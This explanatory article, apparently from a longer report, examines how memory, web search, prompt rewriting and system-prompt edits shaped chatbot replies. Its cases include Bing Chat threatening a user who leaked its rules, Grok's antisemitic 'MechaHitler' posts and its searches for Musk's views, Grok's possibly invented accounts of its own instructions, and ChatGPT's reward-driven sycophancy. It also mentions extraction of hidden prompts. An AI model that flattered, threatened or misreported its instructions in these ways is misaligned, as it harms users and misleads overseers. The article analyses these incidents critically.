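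ChatGPT's memory controls are easy to misunderstand. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete its source. Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it back on. In 2025 Willison worked out that archiving a chat would keep it from influencing later ones. OpenAI now tells people who want to remove a remembered fact to check their archived chats too, so archiving may no longer be enough. Users who want to keep one subject separate can choose project-only memory, which stops chats inside and outside a project from drawing on each other.

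Temporary chats have also changed. In 2024 OpenAI told users that these chats wouldn't use memory. According to *ChatGPT* (Zahn, 2026), a report on the technology site Notebookcheck, an option to use memory in them became available in late August 2026. Screenshots of temporary chats from before and after that change can therefore have the same label but different hidden context.

Even with personalisation off, ChatGPT may draw on limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's work on recognising risks that develop over time. The exception could matter in chats with distressed users, which people often study after something has gone wrong.

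Claude's memory defaults changed within a few months. When Anthropic brought automatic memory to its individual paid plans in October 2025, users had to turn it on, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025). Free users got it in March 2026, and by then the relevant settings were on by default, according to Syracuse University. Anthropic states that memory is now on by default for all individual plans. It also starts on in most workplace accounts created since 31 October 2026, unless a member has turned it off before, but starts off in older ones. In both, the account's owner decides whether members can use it.

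Claude can search past chats, and it keeps a summary of them that the user can read and edit. Anthropic explains that a search appears in the chat as a tool call, so the user can see that it happened. Each project has its own memory, and incognito chats stay out of the history. Saving sensitive topics is off by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

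The evidence for Gemini and Grok is older. Google had launched memory across chats and private chats by September 2025, according to a news report carried by TechYes. Grok's memory across chats was still in beta when Clark and colleagues recorded it in 2025. Both companies may have changed their defaults, so these descriptions are weak evidence of what a Gemini or Grok chat from late 2026 contains.

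### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Researchers have also studied saved memories without asking a model to recite them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses data donated by 80 ChatGPT users, who had requested copies from OpenAI under the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR. The researchers searched the conversations for the message that ChatGPT's bio tool returned after a memory update and found 2,050 entries from 65 of the users, an average of about 32 each.

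To detect user requests, the researchers searched the message before each entry for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save" and "forget". They found an explicit request for 84 entries, or about 4%, and counted the other 96% as entries ChatGPT made without a request.

This method can miss requests. The paper lists only English terms, but more than 60% of the participants lived in Europe, mostly in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. The search might have missed an Italian who wrote "ricordati che" ("remember that"). It could also have missed requests worded differently, such as "keep this in mind". But the main finding would hold even if the search missed four out of five real requests. The true number would then be 420, and about 80% of the entries would still have come without a request.

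The study's second main finding is that 52% of the entries contained psychological information, which included ordinary preferences and goals. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the entries into seven categories, including emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with the model 93% of the time on average. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. Beliefs appeared in only 112 entries, about 5% of the total, but 28 of the 65 people had at least one. According to one such entry, a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

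The third figure, that 84% of memories were grounded in what the user had said, needs more care because it is an average of word overlap. For each memory, the researchers calculated the share of its words (strictly, tokens) that appeared in the user's messages or in that user's earlier memories. The average was 47% when they used only the latest message, 63% with the user's earlier messages in the same chat, and 84% with the longer history. A word is more likely to find a match in a longer text. And because earlier memories count, a mistake in one memory can look grounded when it is repeated in another.

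Word overlap is a particularly poor way to tell a question from a belief. A user might ask, "Could my equation be new physics?" and ChatGPT might save "User believes their equation is new physics." Most of the important words match, but the note records the user's doubt as a conviction. The researchers saw a milder case, in which a request for bands like Nirvana became the memory "User likes Nirvana."

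They also had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the user's history, which is a better test. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some ratings may be too low because GPT-4o didn't see users' uploaded files. If the ratings are roughly right, most memories were accurate, but a user with 32 memories would have about three with weak or no support.

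The sample has other limits. Participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and had to have at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of active use. Nearly three-quarters were men. People who use ChatGPT less, or who would refuse to donate their chats, may have different memories. The study covered only notes written by the bio tool, so it can't show what the chat-history profile contained or how the 2026 system behaves. Dash and colleagues studied how ChatGPT created memories, not how often those memories changed its replies.

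### The same question in two accounts

In an invented example of such a change, two people open new chats and ask, "Is E = mc³ worth writing up?" The first has an empty account, and ChatGPT replies, "Not as it stands. The units don't match, because mc³ is an energy multiplied by a speed."

The second person's memory contains the note "User believes they have found a new physics based on the cube of the speed of light and wants to publish it." ChatGPT replies, "Yes. Open with what the extra factor of c means, because that's the heart of your theory." Because of the note, ChatGPT treated a question about whether the equation was right as a request for help presenting it. In a screenshot of the chat, which doesn't show the note, the model would seem to praise any equation.

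Even with the note, the model might instead write, "I know how much work you've put into this, but the units don't match." This example can't show how much memory makes models more agreeable, but later experiments have measured that.

OpenAI has published real pairs of ChatGPT replies to the same question, one with memory and one without. In one pair, the user asks what to buy to use a type of automatic flash with "my underwater photography setup". ChatGPT gives a general shopping list without memory, but with memory it names the user's camera, housing and lights and recommends a specific part. OpenAI chose these examples to promote the feature and published only one reply for each condition, so they show that memory can greatly change an answer but not how often it does.

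Memory isn't necessarily the cause of the second reply about E = mc³, either. Suppose the model encourages 40% of people who have such a note and 5% of those who don't. If 10,000 people ask and 50 of them have the note, about 20 encouraging replies go to people with the note and nearly 500 to everyone else. Memory would then account for at most 4% of the encouraging replies. The share would be much higher if most people who ask have spent weeks on a theory, which is likely among those who post the answer.

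A note can also lead to stronger notes. The encouraged user returns the next day and writes about "my discovery", which gives the app more to store. Each new chat may then start with a firmer version of the belief than the last.

### The Allan Brooks case

In August 2025 the *New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who talked with ChatGPT for about three weeks that May and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. According to TechYes, the newspaper also linked the rollout of ChatGPT's memory across chats to a rise in reports of "delusional" conversations that August. Memory could plausibly have contributed by carrying a mistaken belief from one chat to the next.

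The timing alone is weak evidence. OpenAI also released an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o in the same month as the new memory feature and soon withdrew it. Press coverage may also have led people to report conversations they would once have kept to themselves. Any of these could have increased the number of reports, so the rise doesn't show what happened in Brooks's case.

A conversation can also go wrong in this way without any memory feature. By the end of a long chat, the visible turns already contain the user's theory and all the praise it received. Memory matters more when the user starts a new chat, which would otherwise begin without that history. It could also matter in a very long chat, because a saved note can remain after the app has dropped the turns it came from.

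The type of account matters too. In May 2025 free users had saved memory, but only paying users had the chat-history profile.

Applying Dash and colleagues' method to a data export would show whether ChatGPT saved notes about the supposed discovery, and when. If the first such note came after the model had begun to praise the theory, saved memory could have prolonged the problem but not started it. The chat-history profile is harder to recover because it isn't among the files the researchers describe. A transcript of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT can therefore show how the belief grew, but not how much each reply depended on memory.

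## How search results and tool outputs shape a reply

A chat app has its system prompt and the user's memories ready before a new chat begins, while search results and other tool output arrive as the model is working on a reply. Anyone who posts online may have written that material, including people discussing the chatbot itself. A model can therefore repeat what a stranger wrote about it that morning, and someone who sees a screenshot of the reply may mistake this for self-knowledge.

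### The retrieval loop

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, describes how a model searches the web. The model receives the user's message and a description of the search tool. If the question seems to need current information, the model writes a search query. Anthropic's software runs the search and adds the results to the context window. The model then writes another query or replies. A single fact usually takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more.

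Write c for everything the model had before it searched, q for its query, d for the text that came back and r for the reply. With one search, the probability of a reply is a sum over all the queries the model might write and all the results it might get:

P(r | c) = Σ P(q | c) × P(d | q) × P(r | c, q, d)

Search results depend on the search engine and on what is online at that moment. When they change, the model's replies can change overnight, even if the company hasn't changed the weights or the system prompt.

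ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question into one or more search queries. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT first searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then uses what it finds to look up a particular drug at a conference. It can also add details from memory and a rough location based on the user's IP address, so two people who type the same words may get different results.

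| Part of the loop | What users can often see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Query | A label showing that the app searched, and in some apps the query | Rewritten wording, and where added details came from |
| Results | Cited pages, sometimes with other relevant links | Results the app or model discarded |
| Page text | A short preview beside a citation | The rest of the text the model received |

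If a baker asked about Saturday trade, a search might return a report on a busy market and a notice of roadworks outside the shop. If the model used only the report, a screenshot would show a confident, cited answer that didn't mention the roadworks. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool let Claude write code that filters the results first, so the notice might never reach the context window.

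Even developers can't read the full search results in their logs, because Anthropic gives them each result's address and title but encrypts the page text, apart from short quotations beside the citations. In the guide's sample reply, Claude gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's date of birth and the town where he was born. The quoted passage includes the date but ends before mentioning the town, so a developer can't tell from the log alone whether the town came from the page or from training.

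### Image requests that users didn't write

Rewriting is easier to notice when the text goes to an image generator. After OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, GPT-4 turned each user's request into a more detailed prompt and sent that to the image model. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the rewriting also removed the names of public figures, made branded objects generic and gave people specific attributes.

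In an early trial, DALL·E 3's pictures of people mostly showed young white women. OpenAI then changed ChatGPT's instructions so that it described a wider range of people when it rewrote users' prompts. The system card includes pictures from before and after this change for the request "A portrait of a veterinarian". Someone who saw only the request and the later pictures might think the image model had learned to draw more varied vets, when much of the variety came from words ChatGPT had added. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes when the user hadn't asked for any.

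The rewriting could also make the image model look worse than it was. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds* describes a UC Berkeley online experiment with 1,891 participants, in which automatic rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage over the older DALL·E 2 by nearly 58%. People who compared the two models through ChatGPT were therefore partly judging how well ChatGPT wrote prompts.

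In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's pictures of people after it produced images that included racially diverse Nazis. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* attributed the problem to Gemini rewriting prompts to add diversity. Google's *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) attributed it to "tuning" meant to show a range of people and did not mention rewriting. "Tuning" could include rewriting, since OpenAI has also used the word for changes to a system prompt. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, wrote only that Gemini "seems to" insert diversity terms, partly because a user had prompted Gemini to describe the process. The evidence for hidden rewriting is therefore stronger for DALL·E 3 than for Gemini.

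### Grok 4's searches for Musk and for its surname

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering contested questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, tested this by asking Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and telling it to answer in one word. On his first attempt, Grok searched the web for Musk's stance and X for Musk's posts on the subject. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel". When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the conflict, 54 of the 64 sources Grok cited were about Musk, according to *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion before answering tough questions*.

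Viewers of Willison's shared link could expand Grok's reasoning and see its search queries and results, which a screenshot of the one-word answer would not have shown.

Willison got Grok to recite its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, which counts against the simplest explanation, that xAI had instructed Grok to consult his views. The prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides when a controversial question needed a search. The recited text may have been incomplete, but the prompt allowed Grok to reveal its instructions when a user asked, so xAI does not seem to have been hiding them.

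Willison guessed that Grok connected the system prompt, which identified xAI as its maker, with the fact that Musk owns xAI. A few days later, xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. The reasoning in Willison's test gave a slightly different motive, that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what caused its behaviour, and xAI's statement included no test results, so the motive remains uncertain.

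The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches, ignored the request for a one-word answer and wrote a long one with a comparison table. When another user asked the original question, Grok looked for its own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". The two one-word answers may have differed because of what Grok found, but with one run of each, the difference could also be due to chance. Grok's habit of looking for Musk's views probably came from training combined with the line about xAI, but that doesn't mean training also gave it a fixed view on the conflict.

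Grok 4 Heavy told users its surname was "Hitler", according to *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*. xAI explained that Grok had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", a name it had used in antisemitic posts earlier that month. A reader who saw only the answer could have taken it as further evidence that the model had a Nazi persona.

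To fix this, xAI added an instruction that outside sources about Grok's identity "cannot be trusted" and that Grok should avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked" (Willison, 2025). The fix is consistent with xAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, because an instruction could also suppress a trained habit.

### Bing Chat and the people who exposed its rules

Search results had already led Bing Chat into disputes about itself in February 2023. Marvin von Hagen, one of the students who had extracted its hidden rules, posted them on Twitter. Days later he asked the chatbot what it knew and thought of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. According to the exchange reproduced in *Bing* (Willison, 2023), the chatbot searched for his name and for "Bing Chat", then described his tweets. It called him "a potential threat to my integrity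 and safety" and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you".

Because the rules had leaked, readers can trace parts of this reply. The details of von Hagen's recent tweets must have come from the search, since the model's own knowledge ended in 2021, according to the rules. The chatbot called its rules "confidential and permanent", as Microsoft had in the hidden text. Von Hagen's question introduced the choice between the rules and his safety. The source of the hostile tone is less clear. Commenters on von Hagen's post, *Sydney (aka Bing) found out I tweeted her rules and is pissed*, attributed it to science fiction in the training data.

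Other users got a similar reaction by giving the chatbot an Ars Technica article about the leak. Reddit user mirobin reported that the chatbot became "very hostile" and invented article titles and links to support its claim that the story was a hoax. When mirobin tried again, it was more civil but still disagreed. For *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article*, Edwards (2023) had two other people run similar prompts. The replies varied, but the chatbot kept insisting the article was wrong, even though Microsoft had confirmed that the method worked.

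These repeats make a forgery or a fluke unlikely, but they don't show that the article caused the hostility, because Bing Chat could also be hostile without reading about itself. In a conversation that Willison quoted, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, and when the user disagreed, it replied, "You have not been a good user." The article may have supplied the subject of the argument, while the hostility may have come from training or the system prompt.

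### How a viral claim can confirm itself

Bing Chat was soon asked about Edwards's report on its reaction, and it called him "the culprit and the enemy", according to Harrison Dupré in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist*. News coverage of the chatbot's reactions gave it more to react to.

Suppose a chatbot gives itself an offensive name in 1% of chats about its identity when it hasn't read about the name, and in 40% when its search results include a viral post about it. If half of these chats retrieve the post, the overall rate rises from 1% to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%. Users would see such replies about twenty times as often, even though the model hadn't changed. They might count each new screenshot as independent evidence for the story, when the story prompted most of the replies.

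To tell this apart from a trained trait, a tester could ask the same question in many fresh chats with search on and off. At the rates above, the chance of seeing at least one offensive name in ten chats would be about 10% with search off and 99.4% if every chat retrieved the viral post. If the name were a trained trait, it should remain common with search off and should also have been common before the story appeared.

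ChatGPT users can try a small version of this test when OpenAI offers the option to regenerate a reply using web search, which it sometimes does. However, a single pair of replies could differ by chance, and turning on search may also change the model or the system prompt. ChatGPT search launched with a specially trained version of GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, and Anthropic's system prompt can differ when search is on.

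A cleaner test would keep the model and instructions fixed and change only the retrieved text. Half the runs could include the viral post, and the other half a copy edited to be about a different chatbot. If the offensive name appeared only with the original post, the tester could attribute it to the retrieved text. The Grok examples from July 2025 don't provide this evidence because they compare runs with different searches, and none shows what Grok would have answered with search off.

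Companies train new models on text from the web, so a model trained after the story spread might repeat it even with search off. The tester would also need a model whose training data ends before the first viral post.

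## Incidents in 2025 whose cause the company named

Outsiders usually have to guess which part of the hidden context produced an odd reply, but in four episodes in 2025 the company named a cause. xAI blamed changes to Grok's instructions in February, May and July, and OpenAI blamed a model update when ChatGPT began to flatter users in April. Only the company can inspect the full request and the model's weights, so its explanation is often the best evidence available. But the company has an interest in which explanation people accept, because a bad line in a prompt is quicker to remove and easier to excuse than a badly trained model.

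### Grok's missing sources in February

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. When users asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it named Elon Musk and Donald Trump, and when they asked who deserved the death penalty, it sometimes named Trump. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) presented this as a rebellion against the model's right-wing creators. xAI stopped the death-penalty answers by adding a line to the prompt, and promised a permanent fix once it found the cause.

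The misinformation answers changed over the weekend of 22 and 23 February. Users who turned on the "Think" setting, which displays Grok's reasoning, saw references to an explicit instruction not to name Trump or Musk. TechCrunch reported in *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) that it had reproduced this once. According to eWeek, a user asked Grok to print all the instructions it followed when choosing sources, and the list included "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A post reproduced in Latin Times (2025) placed the line in the part of the prompt that returns search results.

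The line's effect would have been hard to spot in a finished reply because it changed which sources Grok used. Readers might have seen a careful answer with no clear culprit, without knowing that xAI had told Grok to discard the sources that named one.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made it without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. He added that Musk "was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). By Sunday morning, Grok was again mentioning Trump when TechCrunch asked it about misinformation.

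The recited text, the displayed reasoning, Babuschkin's confirmation and the return of the old answer are together strong evidence that the instruction existed. The account of who added it and why rests only on Babuschkin's word. He also said the episode showed the value of keeping prompts open, although the prompt included a rule that Grok must never display it. According to The Decoder, he said the rule was meant to keep the text from appearing in replies by accident.

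In April, The Decoder asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 about misinformation again. Both now called the question difficult and inconclusive, even when the reporter rephrased it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or an adjustment to the model's output probabilities. The two models have different weights, so the cause could also be something they shared, such as search results or a filter. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more openness about such controls.

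### The South Africa replies in May

On 14 May 2025, people who asked the @grok bot on X ordinary questions got paragraphs about South Africa. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered, then moved on to claims of "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about a plot to exterminate white people (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). It did the same after giving a baseball player's statistics and explaining a message from the Pope in terms of the video game *Fortnite*.

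Someone soon deleted many of the replies, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, which made them hard to check at the source. Screenshots preserved examples, but reporters who tried the bot themselves provided better evidence. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025) describes similar replies from several X accounts. That makes forgery very unlikely and one user's settings or history an unlikely cause.

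Researchers guessed at the cause before xAI commented. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta said xAI was probably adding text to every request. He argued that changing the weights would take longer and would affect only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt but mentioned other possibilities. Careless fine-tuning can make a model apply a new pattern everywhere. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened a concept inside one version of Claude, which then brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to unrelated questions.

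Riedl's examples weaken the second half of Guzdial's argument, since they show that a change inside a model can also produce irrelevant replies. The speed of the episode is better evidence of a prompt edit, because behaviour that appears suddenly and stops within hours is easier to produce by editing a prompt than by training.

| Date, 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Musk shares a claim that roadside crosses in South Africa each stand for a murdered white farmer; Grok corrects it when users ask |
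| 14 May, about 3:15 AM Pacific time | Someone changes the X bot's prompt, according to xAI |
| 14 May, later that day | Users and reporters record the off-topic replies, which stop after a few hours |
| 15 May, daytime | Grok answers normally again |
| 15 May, late evening | xAI publishes its explanation |

xAI's explanation was that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't edit them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement in full. The February change had reportedly slipped through review as well, so xAI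 was fixing a weakness that it had known about for almost three months.

In its statement, xAI did not name the person responsible, quote the altered text or explain how the change got past its controls. The company said it had carried out its own thorough investigation, and it announced no independent audit. In *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, Gizmodo suspected Musk, who had often promoted the theory and whose post Grok had just corrected. Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no proof and that employees might have acted to please him. The early hour of the change suggests little either way, since Musk was travelling in the Middle East, where it was already daytime.

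heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* described the newly published prompts as mostly technical instructions with no sign of political influence. They would look like that if xAI had already restored the earlier version before publishing it. Outsiders could therefore confirm that the strange replies had appeared and stopped, but not that someone had edited the prompt. xAI's account of the prompt is still probably right, because it fits the replies' sudden start and quick end, and because the company gained little by admitting that its controls had failed for a second time.

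### Grok's explanations of itself

Many people simply asked Grok what had happened. It gave them several answers, some of which conflicted.

| When | Who asked | Grok's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | CNBC | It "appears" that someone instructed it to address the topic, probably under Musk's influence |
| 15 May, morning | CNBC | Nobody programmed it to promote such ideas |
| 15 May | Fortune | xAI explicitly directed it to accept the narrative as real |
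| After xAI's statement | A user on X | A "rogue employee" changed its prompts without permission |

Nolan and Smith, writing for Fortune, received the most detailed answer. Grok wrote that xAI's instruction had conflicted with its "core design", that it had since "been adjusted", and that many of the bad replies had disappeared. Some of this was true. But a model keeps no record of earlier requests, and the instruction was probably no longer in the prompt, since Grok's replies were back to normal by then. If so, its account could only have come from the question, search results or text in the conversation.

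Grok's first answer to CNBC shows where such a story can come from. It cited X posts and news reports about Grok's behaviour and said the circumstances suggested a deliberate change to its "programming or training data". Anyone who had read those posts could reasonably have inferred the same. One of CNBC's questions also raised this possibility by asking whether somebody had programmed Grok to discuss the topic.

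A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose Grok's replies blame an instruction from xAI in 90% of chats where the prompt contains one and 5% of chats where it doesn't. A reader who starts at even odds and sees this claim should become about 95% confident that the prompt contains an instruction. Once X is full of speculation about a secret instruction, the claim might appear in 60% of chats without one. The same reader should then be only 60% confident (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)).

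Grok also gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the instruction. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that the text told Grok to accept the narrative as real and to reflect it even in answers to unrelated questions. *Grok Goes Bonkers Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025) recounts Tufekci's warning in the *New York Times* that Grok might have invented the text, because models learn to produce plausible answers. Grok did bring up the narrative in unrelated answers, but its replies fit the instruction to accept it as real less well. In the HBO reply, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical of both narratives", and in others it noted that South African courts had rejected the claim. The text could be genuine and Grok could have followed it badly, or Grok could have written it to fit the replies people were discussing. xAI's statement confirmed that there had been a change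 but not that this was the wording.

The line Grok recited in February was more useful because Grok produced it during the episode, it was a specific rule, and Babuschkin confirmed what it did. Grok's reasoning was less accurate. According to TechCrunch's summary, the reasoning mentioned an order not to name two men, whereas the recited line was an instruction to ignore certain sources. A model's paraphrase of its instructions can therefore mislead readers even when the instructions are real and still in its context window.

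News reports can also wrongly attribute a chatbot's explanation to the company that makes it. In mid-May Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, then attributed this to a "programming error" on 14 May, according to a *Guardian* report that Simanaitis quotes. The Decoder reported on 19 May that xAI had not said whether the reply was connected to the prompt change. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* nevertheless attributes the explanation to xAI. The company may have commented later, or the wording could have come from Grok.

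People sometimes write the posts on the @grok account. In July, xAI's staff used it to post an official apology. A screenshot of a post from "Grok" may therefore show either a model's guess or a company statement.

### Grok's antisemitic posts in July

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", according to PolitiFact. On 4 July 2025, he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. Over that weekend, the company added lines to Grok's published prompt, including instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt after xAI changes* that users had accused Grok of moving to the right.

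That day the @grok bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In the evening xAI stopped its replies and deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. Many observers thought that line was the cause. Patrick Hall told NPR, in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), that earlier changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. A researcher quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* was not convinced that the line was the cause. Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

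Late on 11 July, xAI gave a different account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. xAI said it had updated code "upstream" of the bot, which runs before the model receives the request, at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. The update added a set of "deprecated", or retired, instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 PM on 8 July.

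xAI then ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove one component at a time to see which ones matter. It blamed three passages:

- A line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- An instruction to work out the tone and language of a post and mirror them in the reply.
- An instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to match earlier posts in the same thread, including hateful ones. When Grok replied on X, its input therefore included the retired instructions, which no one outside xAI could see, and the earlier posts, which were public but could be cropped out of a screenshot. Someone who saw only the reply might think Grok had raised the subject itself, when it might have been copying the tone of the earlier posts.

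The line xAI blamed is different from the one it had published and then deleted, though both mention political correctness. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the blamed line was absent from the published history. If xAI's account is right, observers who studied the public files had therefore been looking at the wrong text. The revised prompt xAI published afterwards again allowed politically incorrect claims if Grok had empirical evidence, so the company evidently did not consider that permission dangerous on its own.

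xAI's account explains some facts poorly. Engadget reported that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. Copying a thread's tone would not easily explain these unless earlier posts had set that tone. The retired instructions had presumably been in use before. If they had caused no comparable trouble then, something else must have changed, such as the model or the other instructions. The 7 July update also can't explain the complaints about a rightward turn, which followed the weekend's changes to the published prompt. *No, Grok, No*, by thezvi, describes two stages, a poor start after the 4 July upgrade and then the much worse "MechaHitler" posts.

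xAI also maintained that the fault lay in the instructions and not in the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. This could mean that the company hadn't changed the model on 7 July, which may well be true. It could also mean that the model did not contribute to the posts, which is much harder to believe. None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler. Grok had to get that content from its training, the thread or a search, and then fail to reject it.

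Testing a single model with and without certain instructions can't show how much the model itself contributed to the result. Suppose Grok writes antisemitic replies in 5% of hostile threads with the retired lines and in 0.05% without them. The lines make such replies a hundred times as common, so xAI would be right to call them a cause. But if a rival model given the same lines and threads wrote such replies only 0.1% of the time, Grok would be fifty times as likely to write them. The lines would explain why Grok got worse that night, but much of the difference between Grok and the rival would be due to Grok's training. xAI's account includes no figures from its tests and no comparison with another company's model.

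Critics looked to Grok's training for an explanation. The American Prospect (2025) reported that experts thought Musk was almost certainly fine-tuning Grok, changing its prompt or both, to move it to the right. The magazine cited research in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Hitler. Training a model in one kind of bad behaviour can therefore bring out others, so an attempt to make Grok more provocative could have had wider effects. But the research didn't involve Grok, and it shows only that this is possible. The Decoder complained that xAI had published too little about its training for outsiders to check. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, called Musk's claim to be building an unbiased AI dishonest.

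The retired instructions probably triggered the worst posts, but the model's own contribution is unknown. xAI had the means to test the instructions, and the behaviour began soon after the update the company described. xAI did not give the evidence needed to support its claim about the model.

### ChatGPT's flattery in April

OpenAI mainly blamed training for ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025. The company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost any idea uncritically, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In one test, described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". The visible request steered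 the model toward that reply, but a safer model would have refused.

Some observers suspected the system prompt, and MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed readers to a prompt change that might have caused the problem. Outsiders can extract and compare prompts but can't inspect training, so they may blame a prompt only because they can read it.

On 29 April, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer explanation on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

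To illustrate with invented scores, suppose an honest answer gets 7 points from the main signal and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. On the main signal alone, the honest answer scores higher. But if the ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4 and the flattering one scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9, so training would favour flattery.

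OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Once the wider public used it, the problem became obvious within days. So shared conversations can help reveal a change in behaviour even when they can't identify its cause.

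The company's first remedy was a new system prompt, introduced late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT therefore ran in several configurations within a week.

| Period, 2025 | Model in ChatGPT | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | A mix of old and updated versions during the rollout | OpenAI named no change |
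| 25 April to late on 27 April | Updated version | OpenAI named no change |
| Late on 27 April to 28 April | Updated version | Revised to limit the flattery |
| 28 April to about 29 April | A mix of updated and old versions during the rollback | Not described in detail |
| After the rollback | Old version | OpenAI said it was refining its prompts |

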